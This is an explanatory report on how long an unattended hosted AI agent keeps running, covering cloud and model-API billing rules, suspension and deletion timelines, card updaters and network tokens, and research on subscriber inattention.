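# How long unpaid or auto-renewing cloud accounts keep running

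## What a hosted agent needs in order to keep running

A hosted agent is an AI program that runs unattended on rented computers. The language model that does its reasoning usually runs on the model company's own machines, and the agent reaches it over the internet through a paid interface (an API). To set up an agent, the owner opens accounts with a few companies, gives each of them a card number and starts the program. The owner doesn't need to do anything after that. The agent runs until one of the companies stops providing its service, and when that happens depends mostly on the card and the billing rules and hardly at all on the program.

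### An example agent and its accounts

Take a small agent that reads a list of public websites every night and writes a summary of what is new. It runs on a virtual machine, which is a slice of a large server that a hosting company rents out as if it were a separate computer. It keeps its notes and old summaries in cloud storage from the same company, and it sends the text it collects to a model company's API. Suppose that the machine and the storage cost $15 a month and the model calls $1 a day. (These prices are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

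The documentation for OpenClaw, an agent program that people install on their own machines, lists about a dozen places to run it, from small hosts such as Hetzner and Hostinger to the clouds of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In its cloud setup, the rented server holds the agent's state and working files. The documentation also suggests a setting that makes Linux restart the program two seconds after it exits, so an ordinary crash does not end the agent. Akamai, which rents out such machines, describes the virtual machine as "just running a process" while the AI work happens through calls to the model provider.

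The agent therefore needs two accounts, one with the host and one with the model provider, and it stops working when either account does. If the host stops the machine, everything stops at once, and any credit left with the model provider goes unused. If the model provider refuses the calls, the host keeps charging $15 a month and the program keeps running but gets an error for every request, so a running server is poor evidence that the agent is working.

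The accounts can also fail together. If the owner pays both companies with the same card, the bank can stop both payments by blocking it. The accounts are even more closely linked when the owner buys both services from Google. According to the September 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues*, suspending a billing account stops every service in every linked project, including prepaid use of Google's Gemini models, even if the customer has credit left.

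An agent needs a domain name only for some jobs. The example agent doesn't need one because it only makes outgoing requests. OpenClaw's default setup likewise keeps its control program off the public internet, and the owner connects through an encrypted tunnel. But an agent that receives messages at a web address, or at an email address under its own domain, stops getting them once the domain name stops working.

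The June 2026 Customer Agreement for AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business) requires every account to have a valid email address and a valid form of payment. Losing access to the mailbox would not by itself shut down the machine, but the owner would miss the warnings and probably be unable to reset passwords.

### Three ways of paying

Under postpaid billing, the provider extends credit by supplying the service before charging for it. AWS bills monthly, but its agreement lets it bill more often if it suspects fraud or a risk of non-payment. Google Cloud charges self-service customers whenever their unpaid costs reach a threshold, and again on the first day of the next month. With a threshold of €500, a customer who runs up €1,675 in a month pays €500 three times and then the remaining €175. An agent that costs $15 a month would presumably stay below any such threshold and be charged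 once a month.

With prepaid billing, the customer buys credit first, and usage draws it down. By late 2026 this had become the usual arrangement for model APIs. New API accounts at OpenAI are prepaid, according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* (November 2026). According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, from the same month, most organizations pay with prepaid credit, and some that have an arrangement with the company's sales team receive monthly invoices. Google's *Billing* describes prepayment as the default for new users of the Gemini API, a change that began on 23 March 2026. All three companies offer auto-reload, a setting that charges the card for more credit when the balance falls below a chosen level. At OpenAI it is on by default when a customer sets up billing.

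Hosts that sell by the month or year often use fixed-term billing. Hostinger takes payment upfront for the whole billing cycle and, if auto-renewal is on, charges the saved payment method again for the next one. According to a help page last modified in November 2026 (Hostinger, 2019), it makes that charge 27 days before expiry for a domain name, 14 days before for a yearly or longer hosting plan, and on the day of expiry for a monthly plan.

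The billing type determines how much paid service the agent has left when a charge fails. On a yearly Hostinger plan, the owner has already paid for about two more weeks of service when a renewal fails. If the model account is set to reload at $10, the example agent has about ten days of calls left after a failed reload. On a postpaid account, the customer already owes for the month's usage, so any further service is credit that the provider chooses to extend.

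Without auto-reload or auto-renewal, there may never be a failed charge. An owner who puts $60 into the model account and leaves auto-reload off gives the agent sixty days, whether or not the card still works.

### Who approves the charge

When the host or the model company charges a customer's card, the issuer, which is the bank that gave the customer the card, approves or declines the charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) describes how the charge reaches the issuer. The merchant (here the host or the model company) has its own bank, called the acquiring bank, and usually a payment processor that handles the data. The processor passes the details of the charge to the acquiring bank, which sends them to the issuer over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The issuer's response returns by the same route. American Express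 and Discover shorten the chain by acting as network, issuer and acquiring bank.

The payment processor Stripe explains in *How cards work* that the bank checks for sufficient funds and holds the amount during authorization. Google Cloud tells customers with a declined payment to contact their bank, because Google doesn't decline payments itself.

Nobody in this chain checks whether the cardholder still wants the service. Some banks, particularly in Europe and India, may ask a customer to confirm a purchase by typing in a code, which an absent owner could not do. Otherwise, a merchant can charge a card on file (one whose details it has stored) without the owner's involvement, as long as the card account is open and has enough credit or money available. Stripe notes that stored details can keep working after the bank replaces the card. If one card fails, payment may still go through, because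 AWS's agreement lets it charge any other valid payment method on the account, and Google Cloud accepts a backup card for the same purpose.

### Five moments that are easy to confuse

The number of days people quote for how long an abandoned server lasts often measures something else, so it helps to distinguish five moments.

The attention lapse is the moment the owner stops checking the agent, its bills and its warning emails. Providers can't observe it directly. It may come years before any billing problem, and its main effect is that later warnings go unread. For example, when a payment fails on a pay-as-you-go account on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the customer gets an email and an alert in the web portal, according to *Resolve a past-due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription*, but an owner who has stopped checking may see neither.

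The payment lapse is the first failed charge that nobody ever pays. It can be identified only in hindsight, because a declined charge may go through on a second attempt and change nothing. The grace period is the time from the payment lapse until the machine stops.

In a suspension, the provider stops or restricts the service but would restore it if the customer paid. Closure ends the account, though the owner can sometimes reopen it for a limited time. Deletion permanently removes the machines and the data.

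If the example agent's host were AWS, the five dates might fall as follows. The first two are invented. The intervals after suspension come from a support article that AWS revised in March 2026, and g stands for the grace period. The Customer Agreement sets no minimum for g, because it allows AWS to suspend an account for non-payment immediately upon notice.

| Moment | When | Is the agent working? | What the owner can still do |
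|---|---|---|---|
| Attention lapse | 10 January 2027 | Yes | Anything |
| Payment lapse | 3 September 2028 | Yes | Pay, with no interruption |
| Suspension | g days later | No | Pay and get the service back |
| Closure | 30 days after suspension | No | Reopen the account, for 60 days |
| Deletion | Once the closure is permanent, 90 days after suspension | No | Nothing |

The agent works unattended for 602 + g days. During the 30 and 60 days that follow, the owner can still recover the account and its contents, but the agent no longer runs. The 90-day figure measures this recovery period, not how long an unpaid server keeps running, and it excludes the first twenty months of operation.

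Other providers' waiting periods before deletion also come after the agent has stopped. Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, in its 2024 wording, describes an account that is past due but fully working, then a warned state in which its resources go offline, then a disabled state in which Azure releases the virtual machines and makes storage read-only. The disabled state can last from 1 to 90 days before permanent deletion, and the agent is off throughout. Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* says Azure waits 30 to 90 days after a cancellation in case the customer needs to access or recover the data. Hostinger deletes an inactive hosting plan after 30 days. Google Cloud may remove an unpaid customer's machines after a "protracted period" whose length it does not publish.

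ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, has an *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* for domain names with generic endings such as .com. The seller of an expired name must generally stop it from working before deleting it. The old owner then has 30 days to redeem the name, which does not work during that time either. The seller must also send two reminders before expiry and one after. ICANN recommends giving a contact address outside the domain, since a reminder to an address under a dead domain may never arrive.

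AWS's pages give different recovery periods for closed accounts. According to the support article, a closure becomes permanent after 60 days, but AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* says the owner can still sign in, view active resources and pay old bills for 90 days. These may be separate limits, one for reopening the account and one for paying what is owed.

The table puts "No" beside suspension, which is right for most agents but perhaps not all. In *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, a thread on AWS's support forum, David C says that AWS does not immediately terminate running machines when it suspends an account. The owner loses access to them, every call to an AWS service fails, and charges continue to accrue. The example agent would stop working because it keeps its files in AWS storage and could no longer read or write them. An agent that kept everything on the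 machine's own disk and used a model from another company might conceivably run for a while, but the answer does not settle whether the machine would keep its internet connection.

Suspension can be reversed. If the owner pays the whole debt by card, AWS usually restores services within minutes. Google Cloud warns that customers may have to restart some services by hand.

The sequence is shorter on a prepaid model account, because an empty balance cuts off service as a suspension would, while the account stays open. When a Gemini balance reaches $0, Google stops all the API keys on that billing account at the same time. At both Google and OpenAI, calls may still go through for a short while after the credit runs out. The provider records the overrun as a negative balance and deducts it from the next purchase.

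### Is the bill paid, and is the account used?

Providers suspend accounts that pose security risks or breach their terms. If an agent avoids both, its account must still pass two tests for it to keep running. The account passes the payment test if the last charge went through or, on a prepaid account, if any credit remains. It passes the use test if there has been recent activity on the account. A dormancy rule is one that applies the use test.

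Microsoft counts an Azure subscription as unused when it has had no usage, activity or open support requests for more than twelve months. The customer then gets 30 days' notice before Microsoft blocks the subscription. If nobody acts, Microsoft deletes it 90 days after the block. Microsoft says the policy is meant to reduce the security risk from abandoned subscriptions.

An abandoned agent does not fit that description. Its virtual machine produces metered usage every hour, whether or not anyone reads the summaries, so the twelve-month period never starts. It also passes the payment test, because the card issuer approves the charges without consulting the cardholder. Accounts that fail the use test mostly have nothing running on them, so they cost little or nothing and easily pass the payment test. An agent that spends money each month is close to the opposite case, because only the payment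 test can stop it, and only once the card stops working.

Some use tests require a person, or at least a login. Microsoft (2019) requires the holder of a personal Microsoft account, the kind behind an Outlook mailbox, to sign in at least once every two years, with some exceptions. An agent's work on a server elsewhere does not count as signing in. An owner who signed up for hosting with such a mailbox and then abandoned both could lose the mailbox while the server was still running and the card was still being charged. If a charge later failed, the host's first warning would go to an address that no longer exists.

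## Card expiry and automatic card updates

The expiry date printed on an abandoned agent's card is a poor guide to when the card will stop working. A bank may cancel the card years early because the customer lost it or a thief used the number. Charges can also continue long after the expiry date without any action by the owner.

Merchants can often still charge a stored card after its printed expiry date, for several reasons. When a bank replaces a card, the card network can send the new details to merchants that have the old ones. Some merchants store a substitute number that stays the same when the card is replaced. Some banks also approve charges on expired cards.

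### How the new details reach the merchant

An account updater is a card network service that passes new card numbers and expiry dates from issuers to merchants. Visa's is called Visa Account Updater, and Mastercard's is called Automatic Billing Updater.

Suppose the owner of the example agent pays the host with a Visa card, and the bank replaces the card. As Visa describes the process, the bank reports the change to the updater. Before the next charge, the host (or its acquiring bank) asks Visa for the stored card's latest details. Visa returns the update, and the host corrects its billing file and makes the charge with the new details. Visa doesn't pass on changes of name or address.

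Mastercard (2020) describes nearly the same exchange. The merchant sends its stored card data to the acquiring bank, which submits an inquiry to Mastercard's database. Mastercard compares the stored cards with the changes that issuers have reported and returns the results through the acquiring bank. Mastercard (2025) tells cardholders in a privacy notice that merchants can receive the new details "without the need for you to take further action."

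A merchant that connects directly to Mastercard's updater can subscribe to a card instead of repeatedly checking for updates. According to Mastercard's *FAQ & Support* page for developers, the merchant's system then gets a notice as soon as Mastercard processes a change. The subscription lasts while the card account remains active in the database. Mastercard may delete it if the card expired more than 13 months ago and the issuer has sent no update.

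Real Time Visa Account Updater removes the separate inquiry. According to Cybersource, a payment company that Visa owns, it supplies new card details in the authorization message, so the merchant learns of the change while trying to charge the card. It has been spreading beyond North America. FF News' *J.P. Morgan Payments goes-live with Visa Real Time Account Updater in Europe* reports that it has become available to the bank's European merchants, and FF News' *Visa launches Real Time Visa Account Updater (VAU) in Asia Pacific* reports its launch in selected markets there.

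The updater can return several responses, but only one keeps the agent running without help. The conditions in the table come from the April 2024 edition of Visa's rulebook (Visa, 2024).

| Answer | When the issuer may send it | Consequence for an unattended agent |
|---|---|---|
| New number or expiry date | The card number is active, and a charge using the new details could be approved | The host charges the new card and the agent keeps running |
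| Closed account | The closure is permanent | The stored card is finished |
| Contact cardholder | The cardholder asked the bank to withhold the new details, or the bank cannot or will not give them for risk reasons | The host writes to an owner who isn't reading |
| Opt-out | The cardholder asked the bank to withhold the new details | The host has to get new details from the owner |

The issuer must send a new card number or expiry date within two business days of the card number's activation. If the issuer sends wrong information, it must remove that information within two business days of being notified and send a correction within five.

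These services cover more than expiry. The decline codes that Visa says its updater can help prevent include 54 (expired card), 14 (invalid account number), 46 (closed account), 41 (lost card) and 43 (stolen card). The list doesn't include a code for insufficient funds, which new card details would not fix.

Mastercard's automatic updates also cover card upgrades, cards reissued after fraud, "portfolio sales" (one bank sells its card accounts to another) and "brand flips" (a bank moves its cards to a different network). The host could therefore keep charging an owner whose card now comes from a bank the owner never chose.

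### Numbers that do not change

A network token is a substitute card number that the card network issues. The merchant stores the token and sends it with each charge. The network looks up which card is currently linked to the token and forwards the charge to the bank that issued the card. When the bank replaces the card, the network can link the existing token to the new card, so the merchant's stored token still works.

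A token gives the agent's owner the same result as a successful update, but the merchant has less to do. An updater helps only if the merchant or its bank requests updates or subscribes to them, and then corrects its files. With a token, the network makes the necessary change in its own records. The merchant may still want the new expiry date, for instance to show on a billing page. According to PayPal's *All Fall 2023 Network Updates*, merchants that use the token service of Braintree, PayPal's payment processor, automatically receive such changes through a separate Visa service for tokens.

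A token payment can still fail if the owner closes the card account, leaving no replacement card to link to the token, or if the issuer declines the payment for insufficient funds.

Both networks are pushing merchants towards tokens, mostly through prices. PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide* lists an October 2025 increase, from 0.025% to 0.075%, in Visa's European fee on charges that use neither a token nor an extra authentication step. That month Mastercard raised its Australian fee on charges without tokens from 0.01% to 0.04%. According to Subscription Insider's *Card-Network Changes Tie More Costs to Payment Setup*, Mastercard will also revise its European, British and Irish prices for stored-card charges without tokens from 1 January 2027.

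On a $15 hosting bill, 0.075% is about one cent. Such small sums matter more to companies with millions of customers and to processors that handle cards for many small merchants.

Visa is also trying to make token setup fail less often. In May 2026 it announced that on 30 October it would switch on a service for this purpose for every company that requests tokens for stored cards in the United States, Canada, Asia-Pacific, Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, unless the company opted out. If these efforts work, the expiry date will matter less each year, and an estimate of how long an account keeps running would be too short if it used failure rates from a few years ago.

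### Banks that accept the old date

A charge with the old expiry date may still succeed, even if the merchant has no token and never asks for an update. According to Stripe, merchants can sometimes charge a card after it expires if they saved it beforehand. Banks let some of these charges through to avoid interrupting a service before the customer has had time to update the card details.

Banks also have a commercial motive. Mastercard tells issuers that customers often switch to another payment method when an expired card disrupts a service, and that they tend to blame the bank. An issuer that declines a $15 monthly hosting charge because the card's expiry date is old risks losing future payments to a competitor's card.

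No bank's policy gives a figure for how long issuers keep approving recurring charges with outdated card details, and payment processors describe the period only loosely. *Upcoming Billing Change*, a notice from the processor TabaPay, says that some issuers approve these charges temporarily but that outdated details will eventually lead to a decline. "Temporarily" could mean two months or two years. An estimate of the agent's survival should treat the length of this period as unknown, and probably as varying between banks.

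Stripe says its "expired_card" decline code does not always mean that the card's expiry date has passed. The bank may have replaced a lost card and be rejecting every charge to the old number. An account owner may therefore get an email from the host saying "expired card" when the date on the card is still two years away.

### Mastercard's fee on outdated details

Merchants used to have little reason to update outdated card details if the bank still approved the charges, but Mastercard now gives them a small incentive. Under its Credential Continuity Program, it charges a fee when a merchant makes a recurring charge with outdated details even though its updater had newer ones. Mastercard's public help page and privacy notice for the updater do not mention the fee, so the terms below come from companies that pass it on to merchants.

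TabaPay lists the fee as $0.09 per charge in the United States and Canada. The fee applies if the merchant marks the charge as recurring, uses outdated card details, and attempts the charge at least ten calendar days after the issuer reported the change to the updater. It applies whether or not the bank approves the charge.

A new line for the fee appears on TabaPay's bills from 29 April 2026 for charges originating in the United States and from 28 June 2026 for Canada, according to a notice dated 30 March 2026 in its list of network updates. The fee is older than that in the United States, where PayPal records a rise from $0.03 to $0.09 on 1 April 2025. Merchant Cost Consulting's *Mastercard Credential Continuity Program (CCP) Fee Explained* (2025) reports the same increase. PayPal's guide also gives a start date of 1 February 2026 for Asia-Pacific, again at $0.09, but no date for Canada.

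The Latin American version of the fee is narrower. According to Complete Merchant Solutions' *Fee Adjustments* (2026), it starts on 1 January 2026 and applies only when a new card number was available, not when just the expiry date had changed. Merchants with fewer than 100 recurring transactions a month are exempt. A small Latin American host could therefore charge an expired card for years without paying the fee, as long as the issuer kept approving the charges.

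For the example agent's host, the $0.09 fee is 0.6% of a $15 monthly charge and adds up to $1.08 over a year. Merchant Cost Consulting compares the fee with the price of an automatic update, which it puts at $0.25 at the payment processor Adyen and $0.20 to $0.25 at Stripe. A merchant pays for the update once but pays the fee on every charge, so the update is cheaper from about the third month.

The networks have also been including the cost of updates in general fees. PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026) shows Visa adding its updater to a bundle of services in the United States in April 2026, in Canada in June 2026 and in Europe in April 2027. Mastercard's American bundle already includes its updater. Merchants pay for the bundle on each authorization attempt whether or not they use the updater, so leaving it off saves no network fees. Their processors may still add their own charges.

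The fee is probably not the main reason merchants update cards. A host that loses the example agent loses $180 a year, which is far more than any of these amounts. The fee matters when the old card details still work, because the merchant would otherwise gain nothing by replacing them.

TabaPay counts a card as outdated if the issuer has reported the account closed, so a merchant that keeps trying a closed card pays $0.09 for each failure. This fee can work against the agent because it gives the merchant a reason to give up sooner.

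The fee may not apply to the agent's model account. A monthly hosting bill is presumably labeled as recurring, but an automatic reload of model credit happens whenever the balance runs low rather than on a fixed date, so the model company may label it differently.

### Where updates fail

An update has to pass from the issuer through the network to the merchant, and it can fail at either end.

Issuer support for automatic card updates is best in the United States. Stripe says it can update most American Express, Visa, Mastercard and Discover cards issued there, while support elsewhere varies by country. It adds that nobody can tell in advance whether a particular card supports updates.

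Visa's rulebook explains some of the variation. In 2024 it required issuers in the United States, Canada, most of Europe and parts of Asia-Pacific to enrol their cards in automatic updates. That October, Visa extended the requirement to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Indonesia, several other Asian countries and six Gulf states. It still did not cover Hungary, Türkiye, India or mainland China, and the rule does not list Latin America. Issuers in those places may take part voluntarily.

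Visa's requirement excludes prepaid cards in the United States, Canada, Europe and Asia-Pacific, company cards in the United States but not in Europe, and single-use virtual card numbers everywhere it applies. An agent that an American business paid for with a company Visa card may therefore have less protection from expiry than a hobbyist's agent on a personal one. Mastercard's rules seem to be different. Dollar Bank's *Mastercard Automatic Billing Updater (ABU)* page says that Mastercard requires the service for all consumer and business credit and debit cards.

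Unlike many issuers, merchants can choose whether to take part in automatic card updates. Dollar Bank tells its customers that each merchant makes this choice and decides how often to check for new details. A host that checks once a quarter could submit two or three monthly charges with the old details. Taking part is easiest for merchants that use a processor such as Stripe, which attempts the updates automatically.

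AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud very likely use updaters or network tokens for their customers' cards, since each charges an enormous number of stored cards and loses money on avoidable declines. This is a guess based on their incentives, not on any statement from them, so a survival estimate for an agent on one of these clouds should include the case in which no update arrives.

Automatic updates can also fail if the owner never activates a replacement card, because Visa allows an issuer to report a new number or date only once the card number is active. An owner who has forgotten the agent but still shops with the card will activate the replacement within days of its arrival, so the rule makes little difference in that case. If the owner has died or left the card in a drawer, a new card number will stay inactive and the updater will have nothing to send. If the bank has only renewed the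 date, the number is already active, and Visa's wording seems to allow the issuer to report the new date at once, though banks may not all read it that way.

So charges continue longest when the owner neglects the agent but keeps using the card.

Fraud produces the least predictable replacements. Mastercard lists fraud reissues among the changes that its updater covers, and Visa's covers new numbers for lost and stolen cards. But Visa also lets an issuer withhold the new details for risk reasons and answer "contact cardholder" instead. One bank may pass the new number to every merchant that had the old one, while a more cautious bank makes the customer enter it again. The owner of an unattended agent won't know which kind of bank they have until it happens. (A replacement also prompts some people to review and cancel subscriptions, which is a separate effect.)

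Cardholders can also opt out of automatic updates. Dollar Bank accepts the request by telephone, and Mastercard may delete an account from its database at the cardholder's request. Someone who has forgotten about an agent is unlikely to opt out because of it, but may have done so years earlier for another reason.

Finally, a bank may ask the cardholder for a confirmation code. The European rules behind these requests don't normally stop an unattended agent because, according to PayPal, they exempt recurring and merchant-initiated charges. But the merchant must tell the bank that it is relying on an exemption, or the bank may decline the charge.

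In guidance from December 2025, Visa advises merchants everywhere to attach the identifier of the customer's original payment to each later payment, so that the issuer can see that the customer once agreed to the arrangement. The consent an owner gave when setting up the agent can therefore support charges made years later.

An unattended account looks harder to keep running in India, because banks there may also ask for codes and Visa's 2024 rules did not require them to join the automatic card updater.

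### A card that expires in month 14

Take the example agent again, with its $15 monthly server and its $1 a day of model calls. The owner enters the same Mastercard at both companies in month 1 and stops checking on the agent at the start of month 3. The card is valid until the end of month 14. In month 13 the bank sends a replacement with the same number and a date four years later, and the owner, who uses the card for groceries, activates it. The host charges the card on the first day of each month. (All of these details are invented, as are the bank's decisions below.)

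If the host uses the updater, it asks about the card late in month 14 and receives the new expiry date. The charge on the first day of month 15 then goes through. The card's expiry date can't cause a problem again until month 63, when the host may repeat the process.

Now suppose the host never asks and the bank tolerates the old expiry date, approving the charges in months 15 to 20 but declining the one in month 21. The host pays Mastercard's fee on all seven attempts, $0.63 in total, and the owner notices nothing. If nobody pays the declined charge, the payment lapse occurs at the start of month 21.

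A stricter bank declines the charge at the start of month 15 because the card has expired. The host can still query the updater after the decline, get the new expiry date and charge the card again, perhaps a few days late. If the host only sends emails, the payment lapses as soon as the charge is declined.

| What happens after expiry | Payment lapse | Time the agent runs unattended |
|---|---|---|
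| The host gets the new date | Start of month 63 at the earliest, if expiry is the only threat | At least 60 months + g |
| The host keeps the old date and the bank tolerates it for six charges | Start of month 21 | 18 months + g |
| The host keeps the old date and the bank declines it | Start of month 15 | 12 months + g |

Here g is again the host's grace period. With the same card and the same printed expiry date, an account can keep running for anywhere from one year to five or more, even though the owner does the same thing in every row.

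The table covers only the host's charges, and the model company may handle the card differently. Suppose the host gets the new expiry date but the model company does not, and the bank declines charges that use the old one. The model balance falls to its $10 reload level on the 9th of month 15, the reload fails, and the agent stops working on about the 19th. The host could keep charging $15 a month for nearly four more years, roughly $700 in total.

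## How long payments continue after the owner stops paying attention

A card on file can keep working for years, but the payments end if the owner notices them and cancels, or if the money behind the card runs out. Economists have measured how quickly people cancel ordinary subscriptions. The evidence on the money running out comes mostly from bank contracts, US banking rules and one case from Michigan.

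### What subscribers do when their card changes

Payment records alone don't show whether a subscriber still wants a service. Someone who has paid $10 a month for two years may use it every day or may have forgotten it. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, addressed this by studying the months in which subscribers' cards were replaced. A subscriber who does nothing normally keeps the subscription, but loses it when a new card arrives and the merchant has only the old details. If far more people leave in that month than in others, some of them had probably been paying for a service they no longer wanted.

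The data come from a large US payment card network and cover August 2017 to December 2021. They include ten services, among them entertainment, security, retail goods and newspapers, each with at least 500,000 monthly subscribers in the data. The services are labeled A to J because the agreement with the data provider kept their names secret. The economists followed people whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after they signed up, for about two years. The sample has 635,021 subscriptions.

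The main measure is the retention rate, the share of the original subscribers who are still paying. It fell by an average of 8 percentage points a month in the two-month window around a card replacement, and by 2 points a month at other times. The window is two months long because the records don't show the exact month of replacement. The difference varied widely between services. Service I lost 15 points a month around replacement and 1 point otherwise, while service G lost 5 and 3. A chart in NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals* (2023), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, shows one service dropping from about 75% of its original subscribers to about 52% when their cards changed in month 12.

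Some of these people might have moved the subscription to another card. If so, they would probably have moved other spending too, but the number of grocery purchases on the accounts was the same in the months before and after the replacement.

### The inattention model

To turn the drop into a measure of attention, Einav and colleagues built a small model of one subscriber. Let v be what the service is worth to the subscriber in a given month, minus its price. It starts above zero, since the person chose to sign up, and then drifts:

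v(t) = ρ · v(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here ρ is how much of last month's value carries over, and ε is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation one. The starting values follow an exponential distribution with mean η.

Each month there is a probability λ, called the attention rate, that the subscriber actively decides whether to keep the subscription. If they do, they cancel if its value to them, v, is below zero. If they make no decision, the subscription renews regardless of its value. The model sets λ to 1 in the first month after a card replacement, because the subscriber has to enter the new card details to continue.

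The economists simulated 100,000 subscribers for each service and replacement date, and looked for the values of ρ, λ and η that best reproduced the real retention rates. When λ is low, retention stays nearly flat until the card is replaced and then drops sharply, because unwanted subscriptions accumulate until the new card forces a decision. When λ is high, retention declines steadily and drops only slightly more at the replacement.

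The average λ across the ten services was 0.18. The lowest was 0.045, for service I, and the highest was 0.502, for service G.

If an account owner has the same chance λ of making an active decision each month, the average wait for a decision is 1/λ months, and the chance that n months pass without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ.

| Attention rate | Average wait | No decision within 12 months | No decision within 24 months |
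|---|---|---|---|
| 0.502 (service G) | 2 months | 0.02% | Practically none |
| 0.18 (average of the ten) | 5.6 months | 9% | 0.9% |
| 0.045 (service I) | 22 months | 58% | 33% |

The example agent costs about $45 a month for its server, storage and model calls. An owner who no longer wants it would waste about $250 at the average rate, or about $1,000 at service I's rate, before deciding to stop it.

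### Why the average wait is probably longer than 5.6 months

The 5.6-month figure is the wait at the average attention rate. The average wait across the ten services (the mean of 1/λ) is about 8.6 months, because the few services with very low attention have very long waits that raise the average.

The same thing happens among subscribers to a single service. Suppose half of all owners have a λ of 0.34 and the other half have a λ of 0.02 (both invented). The average λ is still 0.18, but the average wait for a decision rises to 26 months, and the share of owners who make no decision in two years rises from 0.9% to 31%. Almost all the agents still running after two years would belong to the inattentive half.

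How much people differ is less clear. Einav and colleagues compared cardholders who had ever taken a cash advance, which they treat as a sign of low financial sophistication, with those who never had. The average λ was 0.14 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. That gap is modest, but a split on one trait could easily miss most of the variation.

A constant λ also means that someone who hasn't thought about a subscription for three years is as likely to think about it next month as someone who signed up in the spring. That seems wrong for an abandoned server. When the economists let λ change with time since sign-up, it averaged 0.16, so assuming a constant λ does little harm to the estimate over the two years the data cover, but the estimate is less informative about year five.

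In a ten-year simulation of the model in which cards never changed, people who would eventually have cancelled if they had paid full attention stayed subscribed for 34.0 months on average, compared with 13.2 months with full attention. The gap of almost 21 months is much longer than the average wait, partly because v can recover. Someone who checks the bill in a month when the service seems worth its price keeps it, and may not check again for a long time.

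So 1/λ is the better guide to how long payments continue when the owner has lost interest in the agent for good. An owner who half wants the agent, and thinks each time they check that the summaries might be useful, could keep paying for much longer.

### Forgetting, or not wanting the trouble

The same retention rates may instead arise because subscribers know what they are paying for but find cancelling a nuisance. In the study's switching-cost model, subscribers are attentive every month, and making a change takes time and effort worth κ. In an ordinary month, they cancel only if v has fallen below −κ. When their card changes, keeping the service is what takes effort, so they stay only if v is above κ.

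The inattention model and the switching-cost model both predict few cancellations in ordinary months and a jump when the payment card is replaced. Payment records cannot separate the two, because a person who never looked at the bill leaves the same record as one who looked but found cancelling too much trouble. The models fit about equally well for half of the services, and the inattention model fits slightly better for the other half. Some of the estimated switching costs are implausibly large. For three services, they are at least three times the average value new subscribers get from the service after subtracting its price.

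Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the stronger force, though they call their evidence circumstantial. It includes mortgage and health insurance studies that compared the two forces directly, and a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly spending on subscriptions.

The choice of model hardly affects the estimate of how long payments last. The average is 35.5 months in the switching-cost model and 34.0 months in the inattention model. The choice matters more for warnings, because an email can help an owner who has forgotten the agent but does little for one who knows about it and keeps putting off shutting it down.

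### From newspapers to servers

The 0.18 figure is not a measurement of cloud customers. The study left out business cards, and many cloud accounts belong to companies. It also left out prepaid cards and services that don't bill monthly.

Billing frequency could greatly affect how long payments continue. If an owner notices unwanted charges only on card statements, and has an 18% chance of noticing each one, it would take them an average of 5.6 months to notice a monthly charge and 5.6 years to notice a yearly hosting plan.

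The services in the study charged nearly the same amount every month. A few changed their prices by a dollar or two, which had a negligible effect on cancellations. Unlike a newspaper subscription, a cloud bill depends on use and can rise sharply. If a fault makes the example agent repeat its model calls all night, a $45 month could become a $400 month, and many owners would notice. An agent that does the same small job every night has a steady bill, so there is no jump in cost for its owner to notice.

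Cloud companies also send invoices, and they can warn customers when spending passes a chosen limit. These messages should raise λ only if the owner still reads some email. A $45 account will also never trigger a spending warning if the limit is set well above $45.

Cancelling a server may also be harder, although Einav and colleagues note that many newspapers make cancelling difficult too. The owner may have to remember which machine does what, and may worry about deleting something that matters. In the switching-cost model, κ could therefore be larger.

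On balance, these differences seem more likely to lengthen the wait than to shorten it, at least for a small agent with a steady bill. The direction is a guess and the size of the effect is unknown, so applying the whole range from 0.045 to 0.50 is safer than applying the average alone.

### What the drop implies about automatic updates

Retention changed at all ten services when cards were replaced, so automatic updating was incomplete in those years. If every merchant had received every new card number automatically, a replacement would not have forced anyone to decide whether to keep a subscription, and retention should hardly have changed.

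Service I lost about 30% of its original subscribers over the two replacement months, when about 2% would have left anyway. If the other 28% left because the merchant didn't have their new card details, automatic updates reached at most roughly 72% of subscribers. The true share could be much lower, since some people whose payments failed presumably entered the new card and kept their subscriptions. The same calculation for service G gives an upper limit of 96%, which is too high to be informative.

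The true figure could exceed even 72%, because a new card in the mail may remind people to cancel a subscription that would have continued. The sample also excludes the 12% of accounts where people or merchants kept using the old card after the bank issued a new one. Some of those charges may have been for subscriptions that the bank continued to approve.

Einav and colleagues also ran their estimates assuming that only 75% or 50% of subscribers faced a decision when their card changed. The estimate of λ stayed at about 0.17, but the estimated extra revenue from inattention rose from 87% in the main version to 108% and 208%, respectively. If fewer subscribers faced a decision, more subscriptions must have been unwanted to produce the same drop.

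Updaters and network tokens have spread since 2021, so replacing a card today probably interrupts fewer payments. This makes little difference for the average subscriber. In the study's simulations, forcing a decision every 24 months removed only about 8% of the extra revenue from inattention, because most people had already made a decision by then. A failed update would have stopped payments by the least attentive owners, so better updating mostly prolongs the payments that already last longest.

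The economists counted only accounts with at least one purchase in each of the 25 months. This excludes anyone who died, went broke or abandoned the card early in that period, so λ describes living people who still use their cards. For everyone else, how long payments continue depends on the bank.

### When nobody pays the card bill

With a credit card, the issuer pays the host its $15, and the owner owes the issuer. If the owner stops paying the card bill, the host's charges can keep going through until the issuer blocks the card.

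US rules limit how long payments can continue on an unpaid credit card. The Federal Reserve's *Uniform Retail-Credit Classification and Account-Management Policy*, which the US banking regulators issued jointly in 2000, requires banks to write off credit card debt by the end of the month in which it becomes 180 days past due. Although a write-off is an accounting step, the account then closes permanently, according to Chase's *What happens if you can't pay your credit card?*

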